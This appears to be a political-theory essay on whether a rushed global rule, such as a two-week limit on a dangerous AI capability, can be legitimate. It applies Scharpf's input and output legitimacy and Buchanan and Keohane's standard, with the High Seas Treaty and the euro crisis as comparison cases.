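# Input and output legitimacy of global rule-making under time pressure

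## What legitimacy means for global rules, and where the time goes in making them

Global rules are meant to apply to many or all countries. Governments make them through treaties, through standing bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the United Nations (UN) Security Council, and through less formal agreements among officials. This usually takes years. Suppose an artificial intelligence (AI) system is found to have a dangerous ability, and the four or five governments whose companies build such systems expect others to reproduce it within a month. They give themselves two weeks to agree on a limit for every country. Nearly all of the UN's 193 member states will have no part in the talks and no time to study the evidence or consult their parliaments. Apart from fear of the governments that wrote the limit, do those states and their people have any reason to treat it as binding?

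AI has made the question pressing because developers release significantly stronger systems every few months. If developers lost control of one, or if someone found a new means of attack, the harm could spread across borders before an ordinary treaty conference had agreed on its agenda.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

The two-week limit would need legitimacy, and *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, which includes issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. It is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has that right. People may believe that a charming despot has the right to rule when he does not, or distrust a sound agency that does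 have it. A survey in which most people accept a hasty decision is therefore evidence only of sociological legitimacy.

The belief still matters a great deal in practice. Scharpf (2003) explains in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that people who hold it feel obliged to comply even when a rule goes against their interests and they could easily evade it, and that without it a government either becomes ineffective or has to run a police state. He adds that the greater the interests a policy affects, the more justification it needs. A limit on AI would need a lot of justification, because no world police force enforces global rules and the limit would affect large commercial interests and national defence.

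The right to rule has to supply what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason to comply, one that holds whatever one thinks of a rule's merits. A tennis player who has agreed to her club's rules has such a reason to wear white, even if she thinks the dress code is silly. Most governments could not judge a two-week AI limit on its merits before it took effect, so their reason to comply would have to come from who made it and how.

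Legality does not settle whether a global institution is legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane describe an "International Legal Pedigree View", on which an institution is legitimate if states created it by consent and in line with international law. But many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on, and a weak democracy's consent may be barely voluntary, since staying out of a body like the WTO would do it too much harm. Defenders of the view can answer that requiring every state's consent at least protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane reply that it would also give tyrannies a veto, and that weak states have more to fear from powerful states when those states act outside institutions than when they dominate within them. That reply has some force under a deadline, when the alternative to a rushed common rule may be each strong state doing as it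 pleases, but less if the strong states write the rule alone and then invite the rest to sign.

Legitimacy is also a less demanding standard than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, so if they supported only institutions they considered fully just, hardly any would have the support they need to work, and progress towards justice needs working institutions. For example, a hurried AI limit might lock in the lead of the countries that already have the strongest systems. That is arguably unfair, but the right response could still be to comply while pressing for an amendment.

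### Input, output, throughput and accountability

Scharpf distinguishes two sources of legitimacy. Rules have input legitimacy when they respond to the preferences people express ("government by the people"), and output legitimacy when they solve people's common problems ("government for the people"). Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, describe a third source, the quality of the process between input and output, meaning whether policy-makers are accountable and whether the process is transparent, inclusive and open.

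Replacing a broken lift in a block of flats can involve all three kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the residents voting on the replacement and the committee doing what they voted for. Output legitimacy comes from the new lift working. Throughput legitimacy comes from the committee collecting several quotes, posting them in the hall and letting any resident challenge the choice. Schmidt and Wood argue that good procedure cannot make up for a lift that sticks or a vote that never took place, but that bad procedure can undermine both input and output legitimacy. Residents who learn that the treasurer's cousin got the contract will start to doubt both the vote and the lift. Political scientists disagree about whether a good lift can excuse a missing vote.

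Accountability is the part of throughput that critics of global bodies most often find missing. In Buchanan and Keohane's analysis, it requires standards for the rule-makers to meet, information that shows whether they meet them, and some power to penalise them if they don't. In the block of flats, these might be a budget, the accounts, and a vote to replace the committee. It also matters who holds the power to penalise. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, but this does little for the people its rules affect. Five governments that audited one another closely over an AI limit would likewise be accountable only to one another.

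### Where the years go

Ordinary rule-making addresses these demands in stages, along with two others. Epistemic quality is how well a process gathers, checks and uses knowledge, and revisability is the real possibility of changing a rule later. The High Seas Treaty, which covers marine life in the nearly half of the planet's surface beyond any country's jurisdiction, went through every stage at length. The dates below come from the United Nations' history of the talks, Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 19–20 June 2023* (2023), which records them session by session, and IISD's *With 60 Ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to Enter into Force in January 2026* ("BBNJ" stands for the treaty's subject, biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction). The last column is an interpretation of what each stage is for.

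| Stage | What happened | Time | Demand it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | First UN discussion in June 2004; a working group met nine times; in June 2015 the General Assembly decided to seek a treaty | 11 years | Epistemic quality |
| Drafting | A committee proposed the elements; delegates received a first draft in treaty language in August 2019 | 4 years | Epistemic quality, output |
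| Consultation | Delegations argued over successive drafts until March 2023 | 3½ years | Input, throughput |
| Adoption | A working group aligned the text in six languages; governments adopted it by consensus on 19 June 2023 | 3½ months | Throughput, consent of states |
| National approval | The treaty opened for signature on 20 September 2023 and reached 60 ratifications on 19 September 2025 | 2 years | Input, through national institutions |
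| Entry into force | A fixed wait, ending on 17 January 2026 | 120 days | Output (time to prepare) |
| Review | First conference of the parties, due in January 2027 | Continuing | Accountability, revisability |

Negotiators spent very little of this time in session. The treaty conference's sessions, from its organisational meeting in April 2018 to adoption, add up to about 80 days, including weekends, over more than five years. A two-week deadline is roughly the length of one session. Some work continued between sessions. The conference president turned delegates' positions into a paper of options and then into a draft, and during the Covid-19 pandemic delegations exchanged views on an online platform for a year and a half. Negotiators with two weeks would have to do without that work or rely on someone having done it beforehand.

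Two decades of talks did not secure full participation either. When delegates met again in person in March 2022, pandemic rules allowed only two people per delegation in the room and almost no observers. The final articles were settled in more than 36 hours of closed-door consultations. Russia then distanced itself from the consensus, complaining that key issues remained open, though it did not demand a vote. A fast decision should be compared with ordinary practice like this, including its closed-door talks.

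According to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, treaty-makers separated signature from ratification when communications were slow, so that a government could check that its envoy had not exceeded instructions. A government can now check by telephone, but many states still want the interval because they need it to pass legislation and meet constitutional requirements, which are the parts of national approval that connect a treaty to voters.

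The High Seas Treaty was very slow to negotiate and unusually quick to take effect by the standards of other treaties. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* describes a sample of 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009, which took 28 months on average to negotiate, with large variation. *The high seas biodiversity treaty* (Cremers, Rochette and Gordon, 2025) reports that recent environmental treaties took four years on average to get from signature to entry into force, and ocean treaties took twice that.

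### Three clocks

The speed of global rule-making can be measured in at least three ways. One is the time it takes to decide. Deciding on the High Seas Treaty took eight years to the day from the General Assembly's decision to seek a treaty, or 19 years from the first discussion.

After adoption, a rule also takes time to enter into force, and this treaty took two years and seven months. It then bound only its parties, which numbered 83 on the day it entered into force, according to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, and reached 100 in September 2026, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). Only parties can vote on the treaty's further rules. A state that has signed subject to ratification has a weaker obligation, which begins at once. It must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not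 join. An emergency agreement could use that obligation, though the obligation falls well short of a duty to carry out the treaty's terms.

The third clock, the time until governments can change the rule, is easy to overlook on the day of signing. The 1960 convention on the safety of life at sea entered into force in 1965. Governments adopted amendments to it in six years between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, because each needed the active agreement of, typically, two thirds of the parties. The binding text therefore stayed the same as shipping technology changed. In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that incorporated these amendments and made acceptance the default for most technical changes. Under its "tacit acceptance" procedure, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties that own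 at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

This weakens consent, since a ministry with too few staff to study an amendment agrees to it by saying nothing. But the case shows that the third clock, the time it takes to change a rule, depends largely on how the rule is drafted. Negotiators in a hurry can set it in the same session as the rule itself, and they have good reason to. Faude and Abbott's *Is global governance fit for crisis* points out that a crisis combines threat and urgency with uncertainty: nobody fully understands what is happening or what will work. If governments made a rule in two weeks, applied it at once and could not change it for ten years, its mistakes would stay in force long after better information had arrived.

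The choice of forum also affects how long it takes to reach a decision and make it binding. Faude and Abbott argue that formal organisations with legal rules can hold states to their commitments but tend to be slow and resistant to change, while informal forums and networks of regulators move quickly but have little power to enforce. A small group of governments in a hurry will probably start with an informal forum, and may reach a decision quickly without producing a binding rule.

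### Six questions for a fast decision

Comparing fast decisions as different as arms deals and health alerts requires a common set of questions. In *Power and Legitimacy During Emergency Politics*, Schmidt (2024) assessed Europe's response to Covid-19 with indicators that include openness to public debate and legislative deliberation, transparency, oversight by legislatures, restrictions no heavier than the emergency warrants, and a return to normal as soon as possible. These indicators suit countries with parliaments. No world parliament can oversee an emergency, so at the global level more depends on what states can still refuse and when the rule lapses.

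1. **Who took part?** The answer should separate those who could block the decision from those who could only speak, and both from those who merely heard about it.
2. **How long did it take?** This applies to all three clocks.
3. **What consent remained?** States may keep the right to ratify later, to opt out or to withdraw. They may also have given consent in advance, by joining a body with power to decide for them.
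4. **What reasons did the rule-makers publish?** Buchanan and Keohane expect public justification for at least the more controversial and consequential policies, early enough for critics to respond.
5. **What review or expiry did they provide?** A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless its makers renew it, puts the burden on those who want to keep the rule. A promise of review leaves the burden with those who want to end it.
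6. **How did it work out?** Failure is usually visible. Success is harder to establish, because a danger that never arrived may have been smaller than people feared.

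## Whether good results can make up for missing participation

Governments that write a limit on AI in two weeks cannot give most of the world a say in it, so they would have to defend it mainly by its results. Scholars of the European Union (EU) have argued for decades about whether good results can make up for missing participation, because people have little direct control over the EU institutions that make rules for them.

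### What counts as a good result

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, gives two reasons why people should obey decisions they dislike. The input reason is that they or their community made the law, and the output reason is that government gives people some control over problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve.

It is hard to justify a rule by participation alone. If everyone affected must agree, one refusal can block every solution. If a majority decides, the minority has good reason to accept the result only if the majority gave some weight to the minority's welfare, which a vote cannot guarantee. But Scharpf considers effectiveness insufficient too, because "government for the people" also limits what rulers may do. He therefore counts individual rights, independent courts, public debate and the accountability of office-holders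 to voters among the conditions for output legitimacy. A ruler who ended an epidemic by jailing the sick without trial would still lack output legitimacy, despite having solved the problem.

Scharpf adds that people must see themselves as a community before a "common interest" can justify sacrifices by some of them. In an example he borrows from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, Danes would not accept rule by a German majority even if Germany absorbed Denmark and gave them full representation in the German parliament. Scharpf found no political unit above the nation state with as strong a shared identity. An AI danger that threatened everyone might create a common interest, at least in survival, without a shared identity, but that would not settle which countries should give up what.

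Critics had objected that Scharpf treated output legitimacy as equal to input legitimacy. In *Die Euro-Rettung als Demokratieproblem* (2013), a lecture on the euro rescue as a problem for democracy, he replied that he would now put output first. He argued that coercion can be justified only if it serves the general interest and justice among the governed, and that democracy is a later addition that depends on many preconditions. He still described elections as the most important safeguard of output legitimacy, because voters can remove a failing government before its failures discredit the whole system. No election can remove the people who make a global rule. Scharpf's ranking therefore supports a five-government AI limit less than it first appears to, since the limit would depend on good results without the safeguard he relies on to keep them good.

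Steffek (2015), in *The output legitimacy of international organizations and the global public interest*, also rejects the common view that output legitimacy means the same as effectiveness. He asks whether an organisation's results serve the global public interest, which depends on whether the organisation can keep powerful factions in check, protect human rights and base its decisions on good knowledge. An AI limit could stop every dangerous project and still fail this test if, for example, the leading companies had shaped it to shut out competitors.

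Steffek accepts that international organisations may need some protection from political pressure, because powerful groups can use the channels of participation too. This is one argument for a short, closed negotiation, since lobbyists have less time to influence it. The argument is weak where the best-connected companies can reach a minister by telephone. Steffek also warns of technocratic paternalism, in which officials act on the interests they assume people have and are never confronted with the interests people express. He wants arrangements that allow a wide debate when one is needed but still protect decisions from factions. A two-week deadline cuts that debate short when officials are relying most on assumptions.

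### A deal can be good overall and bad for one country

Scharpf's 1998 paper uses a small model of negotiation to show why "it works" is an incomplete defence. Countries A, B and C share a problem they can solve only together. The possible policies lie on a line, with no agreement at 0. Citizens of A prefer policy 1, citizens of B policy 3 and citizens of C policy 5. A country's loss is the distance between the outcome and the policy its citizens prefer.

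| Outcome | Loss to A | Loss to B | Loss to C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement (0) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Policy 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Policy 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Policy 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Policy 3 has the lowest total loss, but A would rather have no agreement. B and C can win A over by paying it one unit each. A's loss then falls to zero, and B and C are left with losses of 1 and 3, which is still better for them than policy 1. Every country gains compared with no agreement. Scharpf thinks a country can reasonably ask for little beyond such a gain and an outcome as close to its own aims as the bargaining allows.

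Reaching agreement this way weakens input legitimacy. Negotiators could not have agreed if they had been strictly bound by their citizens' first preferences. To find the best deal, they also had to be frank with one another, which is difficult when talks are fully public, so they cannot fully explain at home why they settled where they did. Parliaments can only accept or reject the finished text, and no single government is accountable for it.

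Suppose, going beyond Scharpf's example, that B and C are in a hurry and can impose policy 3 without A. The total loss still falls from 9 to 4, so they can correctly claim a large overall improvement, but A is worse off than before and nobody has compensated it. The same could happen to a state outside a two-week AI negotiation if the limit blocked a promising industry there and the danger fell mainly on others.

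A more severe threat strengthens the case for binding countries that took no part. If A would lose 10 instead of 1 without an agreement, policy 3 would leave it much better off even if it received no payment. But this case relies on an estimate of what would have happened to A without an agreement, made by people who had no time to ask A about it.

### Replacement, minimum or endorsement

In *European Emergency Politics and the Question of Legitimacy*, Schmidt (2021) asks whether effective outcomes can make up for suspended responsiveness and accountable procedure. She notes that EU scholars have often assumed that in ordinary times good performance can excuse a lack of involvement, and voters' consent can excuse poor performance. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, she counts efficacy, accountability and openness as parts of throughput. These can conflict in an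 emergency, when officials may decide more efficiently because they consult and disclose less.

One answer to Schmidt's question is that output can replace input. Of the writers Schmidt discusses, the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen comes closest to this view. He suggests a proportionality test, under which emergency measures may be justified if they do more good than harm, either because nothing else would work or because they are effective. He adds that the result may depend on whether the winners, the losers or independent observers judge the measures, and that passing the test does not justify keeping them after the emergency.

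Another answer is that input and output legitimacy each have a minimum, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortfall in the other. Scharpf's conditions support this view, since he ranks output first but does not let it override basic rights. The political theorist Jonathan White is stricter. Schmidt reads him as giving "a resounding 'no'", because emergency methods damage representation and accountability whatever they achieve. Someone could believe in a minimum without going that far, and accept postponing a vote by a month, for example, but not abolishing it. It is hard to decide where to set the minimum, because a requirement that every state consent would rule out any fast global rule, while nearly any rule could meet a requirement that every state receive a copy.

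On a third view, a rule's results count toward its legitimacy only if the people bound by the rule later endorse it. This view is appealing as a reply to paternalism because the people affected decide whether the results were good. Schmidt's article suggests they might do so in the "slow-burning" phase of a crisis, which leaves time to reflect and amend, unlike the "fast-burning" phase, when leaders must act to avert disaster.

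But leaders influence the later judgement. Schmidt finds that emergency practices tended to become normal where they appeared to work and leaders also argued for them persuasively, so endorsement may partly reflect good advocacy. Endorsement also comes too late to guide behaviour at the start, when a government that must halt an AI project immediately needs a reason to comply.

### The euro crisis as a test

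The euro is a test of these views because governments created the currency slowly and with wide consent, then rescued it in haste. They agreed unanimously on a monetary union with one central bank, the European Central Bank (ECB), and national parliaments or referendums ratified the plan after much debate. The bank was to be independent of voters, so the case for it rested on its expected results, stable prices that would bring steady growth.

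In *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity and Its Collapse*, Scharpf (2012) argues that this expectation came from a mistaken theory. A national central bank can set its interest rate to suit one economy, but the ECB had to set one rate for very different economies. Economists, mainly American, had warned about this before the euro's launch, but governments disregarded them. The common rate was too high for Germany, which had a deep recession between 2001 and 2005, and too low for Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, where cheap credit fed a boom.

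When international lending dried up in 2008, those five economies suffered most, and by early 2010 Greece was close to being unable to pay its debts. Other governments began to fear for their banks and then for the euro itself. By May they were ready to ignore the treaty rule against bailing one another out. In return for loans, they demanded severe budget cuts, public-sector layoffs and higher consumption taxes, which reduced spending in economies that were already shrinking. Scharpf reports that by 2013 unemployment in Greece and Spain had passed 25 per cent. His economic diagnosis is disputed. Germany and its allies blamed irresponsible borrowing, an explanation he thinks roughly fits Greece but none of the other four.

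If good results can make up for missing participation, some parts of the rescue are easier to justify than others. Scharpf accepts that governments could defend the first measures, taken to avert imminent insolvency, as an emergency regime, but he doesn't extend this defence to the permanent supervision of national budgets that followed. In July 2012 he wrote that more than two years of failure had made the output arguments for the loans and their conditions largely implausible.

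On 26 July 2012, Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, promised that the bank would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro" within its mandate. The promise stopped the market attacks, and the bank never had to use the bond-buying programme that went with it. Schmidt argues that this success, and the later recovery, can outweigh doubts about how far the bank had stretched its mandate. An unelected body thus has a stronger claim to output legitimacy than the elected governments do, which supports the idea that good results can partly make up for missing participation.

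Schmidt's evidence against those governments is weaker. She cites surveys in which trust in the EU fell from 57 per cent in 2007 to 31 per cent between 2011 and 2014, and had recovered only to 43 per cent by 2019. These figures measure sociological legitimacy for the EU as a whole. They also start before the 2008 financial crisis, which would probably have reduced trust under any policy. The weak economic performance she also cites is better evidence of poor output.

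Judging by results alone also misses part of what went wrong. In May 2011 every Portuguese party with a chance of governing had to promise to carry out the loan conditions whatever the outcome of the coming election. Scharpf argues that German voters can authorise their government to take on obligations for Germany, but not to impose heavy sacrifices on the Portuguese. That objection would stand even if the cuts had brought a quick recovery. The ECB also sent secret letters to heads of government, threatening to withdraw support unless they made major spending cuts at once. Schmidt considers the letters illegitimate on input and throughput grounds, though some might defend them as necessary to save the euro.

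Later endorsement roughly matched how well each policy was judged to have worked. Governments gradually softened the budget rules and suspended them when Covid-19 arrived, while the ECB's bond purchases became normal policy. But most of this endorsement came from governments and the European Parliament. Greek workers who had lost their jobs in 2011 had no vote on these decisions, and Germany's Constitutional Court was still questioning the legality of the bond purchases in 2020.

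The idea of a minimum fits this record best. It lets us approve of Draghi's promise and condemn the secret letters without waiting for the unemployment figures, even though the same bank was trying to save the same currency in both cases. The Portuguese case also suggests one possible minimum on the input side, which is that rule-makers should not make it pointless for the people who bear the burden to vote against them. For an AI limit, this might mean that a state that objects can still force a review.

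### Legitimacy on a forecast

When governments adopt an AI limit after two weeks of talks, they have no results yet and can say only that they expect it to work. Their claim to output legitimacy is therefore a forecast that the danger is real, that the limit will reduce it, and that the burden will be bearable for those who had no say. If negotiators were 80 per cent sure of each of these, and the three were independent, the chance that all of them held would be about 51 per cent. That could easily justify acting to avoid a catastrophe, but it is a much weaker claim than "this rule solves your problem".

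Judgments about output legitimacy can remain provisional for years. Schmidt's 2021 article found the output legitimacy of the EU's economic response to Covid-19 "generally assured" only nine months after governments had agreed on a recovery fund, too early to know what the money would achieve. Her 2024 audit of the wider response drew on more evidence. It concluded that, with a few exceptions, good outcomes had balanced the losses in participation and procedure, which was consistent with her earlier forecast.

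Uncertainty about the effects of removing a bad rule can also keep it in place. Scharpf observed in 2012 that Greece might leave the euro, but that the effects were too unpredictable for a proposal to leave to win the trust that output legitimacy requires. The existing policy stayed in place even though its results no longer justified it. A hurried limit on AI could become similarly hard to remove within months, once companies and ministries had adapted to it and nobody could predict what removing it would do.

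Defenders of output legitimacy can argue that every new rule relies on a forecast, so if forecasts could never bind anyone, no new rule could. When governments adopted the High Seas Treaty, nobody knew whether it would protect marine life, and the founders of the euro got their forecast wrong despite years of debate. On this view, whether a forecast is a good enough reason to comply depends on whether the forecasters deserve trust. A government that cannot assess the evidence in time may still have good reason to rely on people with a record of accurate warnings and nothing to gain from a false alarm, especially if independent experts have seen the same data. Defenders would add that waiting also relies on a forecast that the danger will hold off, and that the limit only needs to be better than the available alternatives.

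Critics can accept all this and still ask who makes the forecast and who is harmed if it is wrong. In an AI emergency, the governments predicting disaster might be those whose companies would benefit from a freeze. In *The Answer to Emergency is Politics from Below*, a Reset DOC interview about the pandemic, White points out that policy-makers sometimes use a crisis to rationalise a change they already wanted. Experts may be able to estimate the chance of an attack without being entitled to decide how much economic growth a poor country should give up to reduce it. Forecasters can also cling to a failed theory. Scharpf thinks the damage done by the loan conditions was easy to foresee, yet creditors kept demanding cuts as the economies shrank. On this view, a forecast can at most justify temporary compliance, provided that basic rights stay intact and those who bear the burden can contest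 it.

Both answers leave room for provisional compliance, and both depend on outsiders being able to check the forecast. They differ most over heavy, lasting sacrifices by people who have no say in the rules, and on this point the critics have the better case. Scharpf himself holds that greater sacrifices need more justification, so a forecast that justifies a three-month pause in training AI systems may be far too weak to justify a ten-year ban.

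A way to check the forecast can be arranged quickly. Scharpf (1998) stresses publicity and contestation because people who must argue in public have to appeal to the public interest, and opponents can then question their sincerity. Negotiators could bargain in private and still publish, with the text, the harm they expect, the effect they predict the limit will have, and the findings that would prove them wrong. Draghi's promise was easy to check because bond markets responded. An AI limit has no comparable measure, so negotiators would have to choose indicators they could observe, such as whether independent testers can reproduce the dangerous ability, and write into the rule what happens if they cannot.

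## The Buchanan and Keohane standard applied to a deadline

If a hurried rule depends on a forecast, outsiders need some way to check it. The standard Buchanan and Keohane proposed in 2006 takes this need into account. They meant it as a middle way between relying on the consent of states and demanding world democracy. Under their standard, democratic states should continue to consent to a global institution, the institution should pass three substantive tests, and outsiders should be able to find out whether it passes and press for changes.

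Buchanan and Keohane had standing bodies such as the WTO in mind, and much of their wording concerns conduct over time. For example, an institution must not "persist" in serious injustice or show "a pattern" of departing from its own procedures. Five governments that began talks on an AI limit two weeks ago have no such record to judge. They can meet some of the criteria on the day they sign, but others only after months of good behaviour.

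### Why a world vote is not required

Buchanan and Keohane reject, at least for now, the view that a global institution is legitimate only if everyone has an equal say in it. No existing political structure could give everyone that say, and a federation of today's states would include many undemocratic ones. The world also lacks a public that regularly discusses common problems and agrees on which to decide together. Nobody could create these conditions in two weeks, and probably not in twenty years, so the lack of a world vote is no more an objection to a fast decision than to a slow one.

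In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) gives a different reason, which matters more for AI. He responds to the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who rejects global democracy partly because people in different countries have unequal stakes in common decisions. Lefkowitz thinks we must first ask whether people need common rules at all. If they can treat one another justly by limiting their dealings, they may choose whether to share rules. Two countries may decline to form a common market, but they may not decline to share rules against aggression or rules on who is responsible for pollution that crosses a border.

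An AI system that could cause harm worldwide looks more like pollution than trade. If so, every country may have a duty to accept some common limit, even if it had no part in the talks. It doesn't follow that every country must accept the particular limit five governments wrote.

### Consent that continues

Buchanan and Keohane give more weight to the consent of democratic states than to the consent of states in general, but they do not consider it sufficient. Voters have little influence over what officials in a distant global body do in their name. Democratic governments also answer to their own citizens, so they may consent to rules that harm foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane do not consider every democracy's consent necessary either, since a democracy waging an unjust war could hardly make a global body illegitimate by opposing that body's efforts to stop the war. They settle on a strong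 presumption that a global institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights. They suggest that states might show this consent by periodically reaffirming the founding treaty.

The requirement that consent be "ongoing" helps negotiators in a hurry. They cannot show on day 14 that democracies will keep consenting, but they can set a date by which each must consent again. For example, an AI limit could lapse after six months unless a stated number of democracies, including some from outside the original group, voted to keep it. Until that vote, however, the limit would apply to democracies that had never agreed to it, so it would be presumed illegitimate.

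The political theorist Johan Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, doubts that this consent can do much to establish legitimacy. He asks why consent should be a condition at all if weak states have no real choice and voters have only nominal influence. Buchanan and Keohane's partial answer is that pressure from outside groups helps make up for the weaknesses of consent. They have no answer to his other question, about how to count consent, such as whether India and Iceland should count equally and what happens when democracies disagree. In an ordinary negotiation, years of argument may make this question less important, but under a deadline, three democracies in the room could claim to have the consent of democracies while dozens of others were still waiting to see the text.

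Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, sets out more precise conditions for refusal. A state is not bound if it refuses in good faith, for reasons on which reasonable people can differ, and proposes a workable alternative. It is still bound if it is free-riding, if its refusal would defeat an aim that all states must pursue, or if its reasons are irrational. His example of irrationality is a government that rejects what 97 per cent of well-informed scientists believe about climate change.

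Two weeks after the discovery of a dangerous AI ability, few independent scientists would have examined it, so there would be no scientific consensus for a state to reject. Most refusals would then be reasonable on Christiano's account, and other states would have little right to punish them. They would gain that right as independent laboratories confirmed the finding. The five governments might reply that one hold-out could defeat the whole limit, but that matters only if the danger is real, which the hold-out may dispute. The reply is stronger against a government that accepts the danger and invites the banned projects to move to its territory.

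### A short list of rights

The first substantive test, minimal moral acceptability, is the easiest to meet quickly because it consists mostly of prohibitions. A global institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which for Buchanan and Keohane include physical security, liberty and subsistence. Lawyers could compare a draft AI limit with this list in a day. They should remove a clause that let police hold engineers indefinitely without charge, and they would want an exception for data centres that hospitals rely on.

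The test allows for honest mistakes, since a body that accidentally cut off a hospital and restored service at once would not have persisted in an injustice. It also does not require a body to do all the good it can. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The five governments could therefore pass the test without compensating poor countries for lost growth.

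That is also the test's main limitation. Buchanan and Keohane concede that it does not answer the common complaint that rich countries dominate global institutions and take an unfair share of the benefits. Karlsson Schaffer goes further, arguing that even the short list of rights rests on agreement among a small group of philosophers. His objection is stronger in an emergency, when governments that accept a right to liberty may still disagree about whether the threat justifies detention without trial. Checking the text takes a day, but settling such disputes requires a court or another body that people can go to afterwards.

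### Comparative benefit when alternatives disappear

For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution has comparative benefit if no alternative that is feasible, morally acceptable and accessible without excessive transition costs would do significantly better. They do not discuss deadlines, but a deadline directly affects which alternatives are feasible.

| Option | Time needed | Share of expected harm prevented |
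|---|---|---|
| Voluntary halt by the leading companies | 3 days | 30% |
| Limit written by five governments | 2 weeks | 50% |
| The same limit, revised after comments from twenty other states | 4 weeks | 70% |
| Treaty negotiated by all UN members | 2 years | 80% |

If the danger will arrive in two weeks, the five-government limit is the best option available and passes easily. If the danger is four weeks away, the revised version becomes feasible, and the original limit probably fails because it would prevent much less harm. The original limit is no worse in the second case, since only the date differs.

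Whoever sets the deadline therefore has great influence over whether the rule appears legitimate. In the AI case, the same five governments would estimate when others could reproduce the dangerous ability, decide how long to talk, and then defend the result as the best anyone could do in the time. They could abuse this position without lying. For example, they might expect the danger in a month, allow two weeks for talks because ministers have other engagements, and never ask what they could have achieved in the other two weeks. To guard against this, they could publish their estimate of when the danger will arrive, keep it separate from their timetable, and list the options they rejected as too slow. They should also explain why a weaker temporary measure, such as the companies' halt, could not have gained time for wider talks.

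Governments can also make alternatives infeasible by failing to prepare. A group of states that had agreed in advance on whom to consult in an AI emergency might get comments from twenty governments in days. Buchanan and Keohane hold that when an institution remains much less effective than it could be, outsiders have reason to think its leaders are incompetent or not serious about its purpose. Outsiders could fairly suspect the same of governments that had years of warning and used their own lack of preparation as an excuse, especially if they did so a second time.

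Comparative benefit must be reassessed as circumstances change. Options that were too slow in week two become feasible within months, so a limit that met the standard when governments signed it may later fail it. Its defenders could then point to the transition costs of replacing it. The best protection is to start work on the slower, better option the day the fast one takes effect.

Karlsson Schaffer asks whose benefit counts, which is a problem under any timetable. He imagines an international body to prevent irregular migration, which might please the governments of both rich and poor countries while leaving migrants worse off. Buchanan and Keohane mention both states and individuals but do not say how to weigh them when their interests conflict. The "expected harm" in the table involves the same choice without showing it, because a total can fall while one country ends up worse off, as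 in Scharpf's three-country model.

### Integrity takes time

Institutional integrity is the test least suited to a new body. An institution fails it when it grossly and repeatedly departs from its own procedures or stated goals. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food and other humanitarian goods. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle. The most damaging charge was that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own accountability procedures.

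No outsider could have found such a pattern in the programme's first two weeks. A newly formed group of five governments would pass only because it had not yet had time to misbehave, so passing should not reassure anyone. The evidence would come later, from how the group treated those with ties to its members. In the 1990s, according to research by Randall Stone that Buchanan and Keohane cite, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI limit would fail in the same way if inspectors closed a laboratory in a small country but gave an extension to a company in one of the five.

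An established organisation would have a record to judge, but it might begin its response to an emergency by breaking its own rules, skipping required votes or notice periods to meet the deadline. A single breach would not amount to a pattern, but it would make the next one easier to excuse. The organisation could avoid this by adopting a faster procedure for emergencies beforehand.

### What outsiders can find out

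Applying any of the three tests requires facts that insiders can hide, and people who have the facts will still disagree about the standards. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add three "epistemic virtues", which concern how an institution handles knowledge. The institution should produce reliable information about what everyone is supposed to do, so that states can coordinate. It should have narrow transparency, which means giving those already entitled to judge it the information they need in a usable form. It should also be open to changes in the terms of accountability, including who is entitled to judge it and by what standards. This openness requires broad transparency, because critics who want such changes are often people the institution does not yet answer to.

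Negotiators can supply the coordinating information on the first day if the rule is clear about which systems it covers, what their developers must stop doing and when they must stop. Narrow transparency might take a few days longer. Publishing a thousand pages of test results would not achieve it, because Buchanan and Keohane also require information to be affordable to obtain, properly interpreted and sent to people with a reason to use it. The five governments could do this by briefing their own parliamentary committees, with independent specialists there to explain the results.

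Broad transparency is harder, partly because details of a dangerous AI ability could help someone reproduce it. Buchanan and Keohane treat persistent secrecy as evidence in itself that something is wrong, just as a buyer would suspect a used car that the seller won't let a mechanic inspect. But an honest government would have as much reason to withhold these details as a dishonest one, so secrecy would be weak evidence of dishonesty. The five governments could still let states outside the talks each nominate experts to examine the system under secure conditions and report whether the danger was real.

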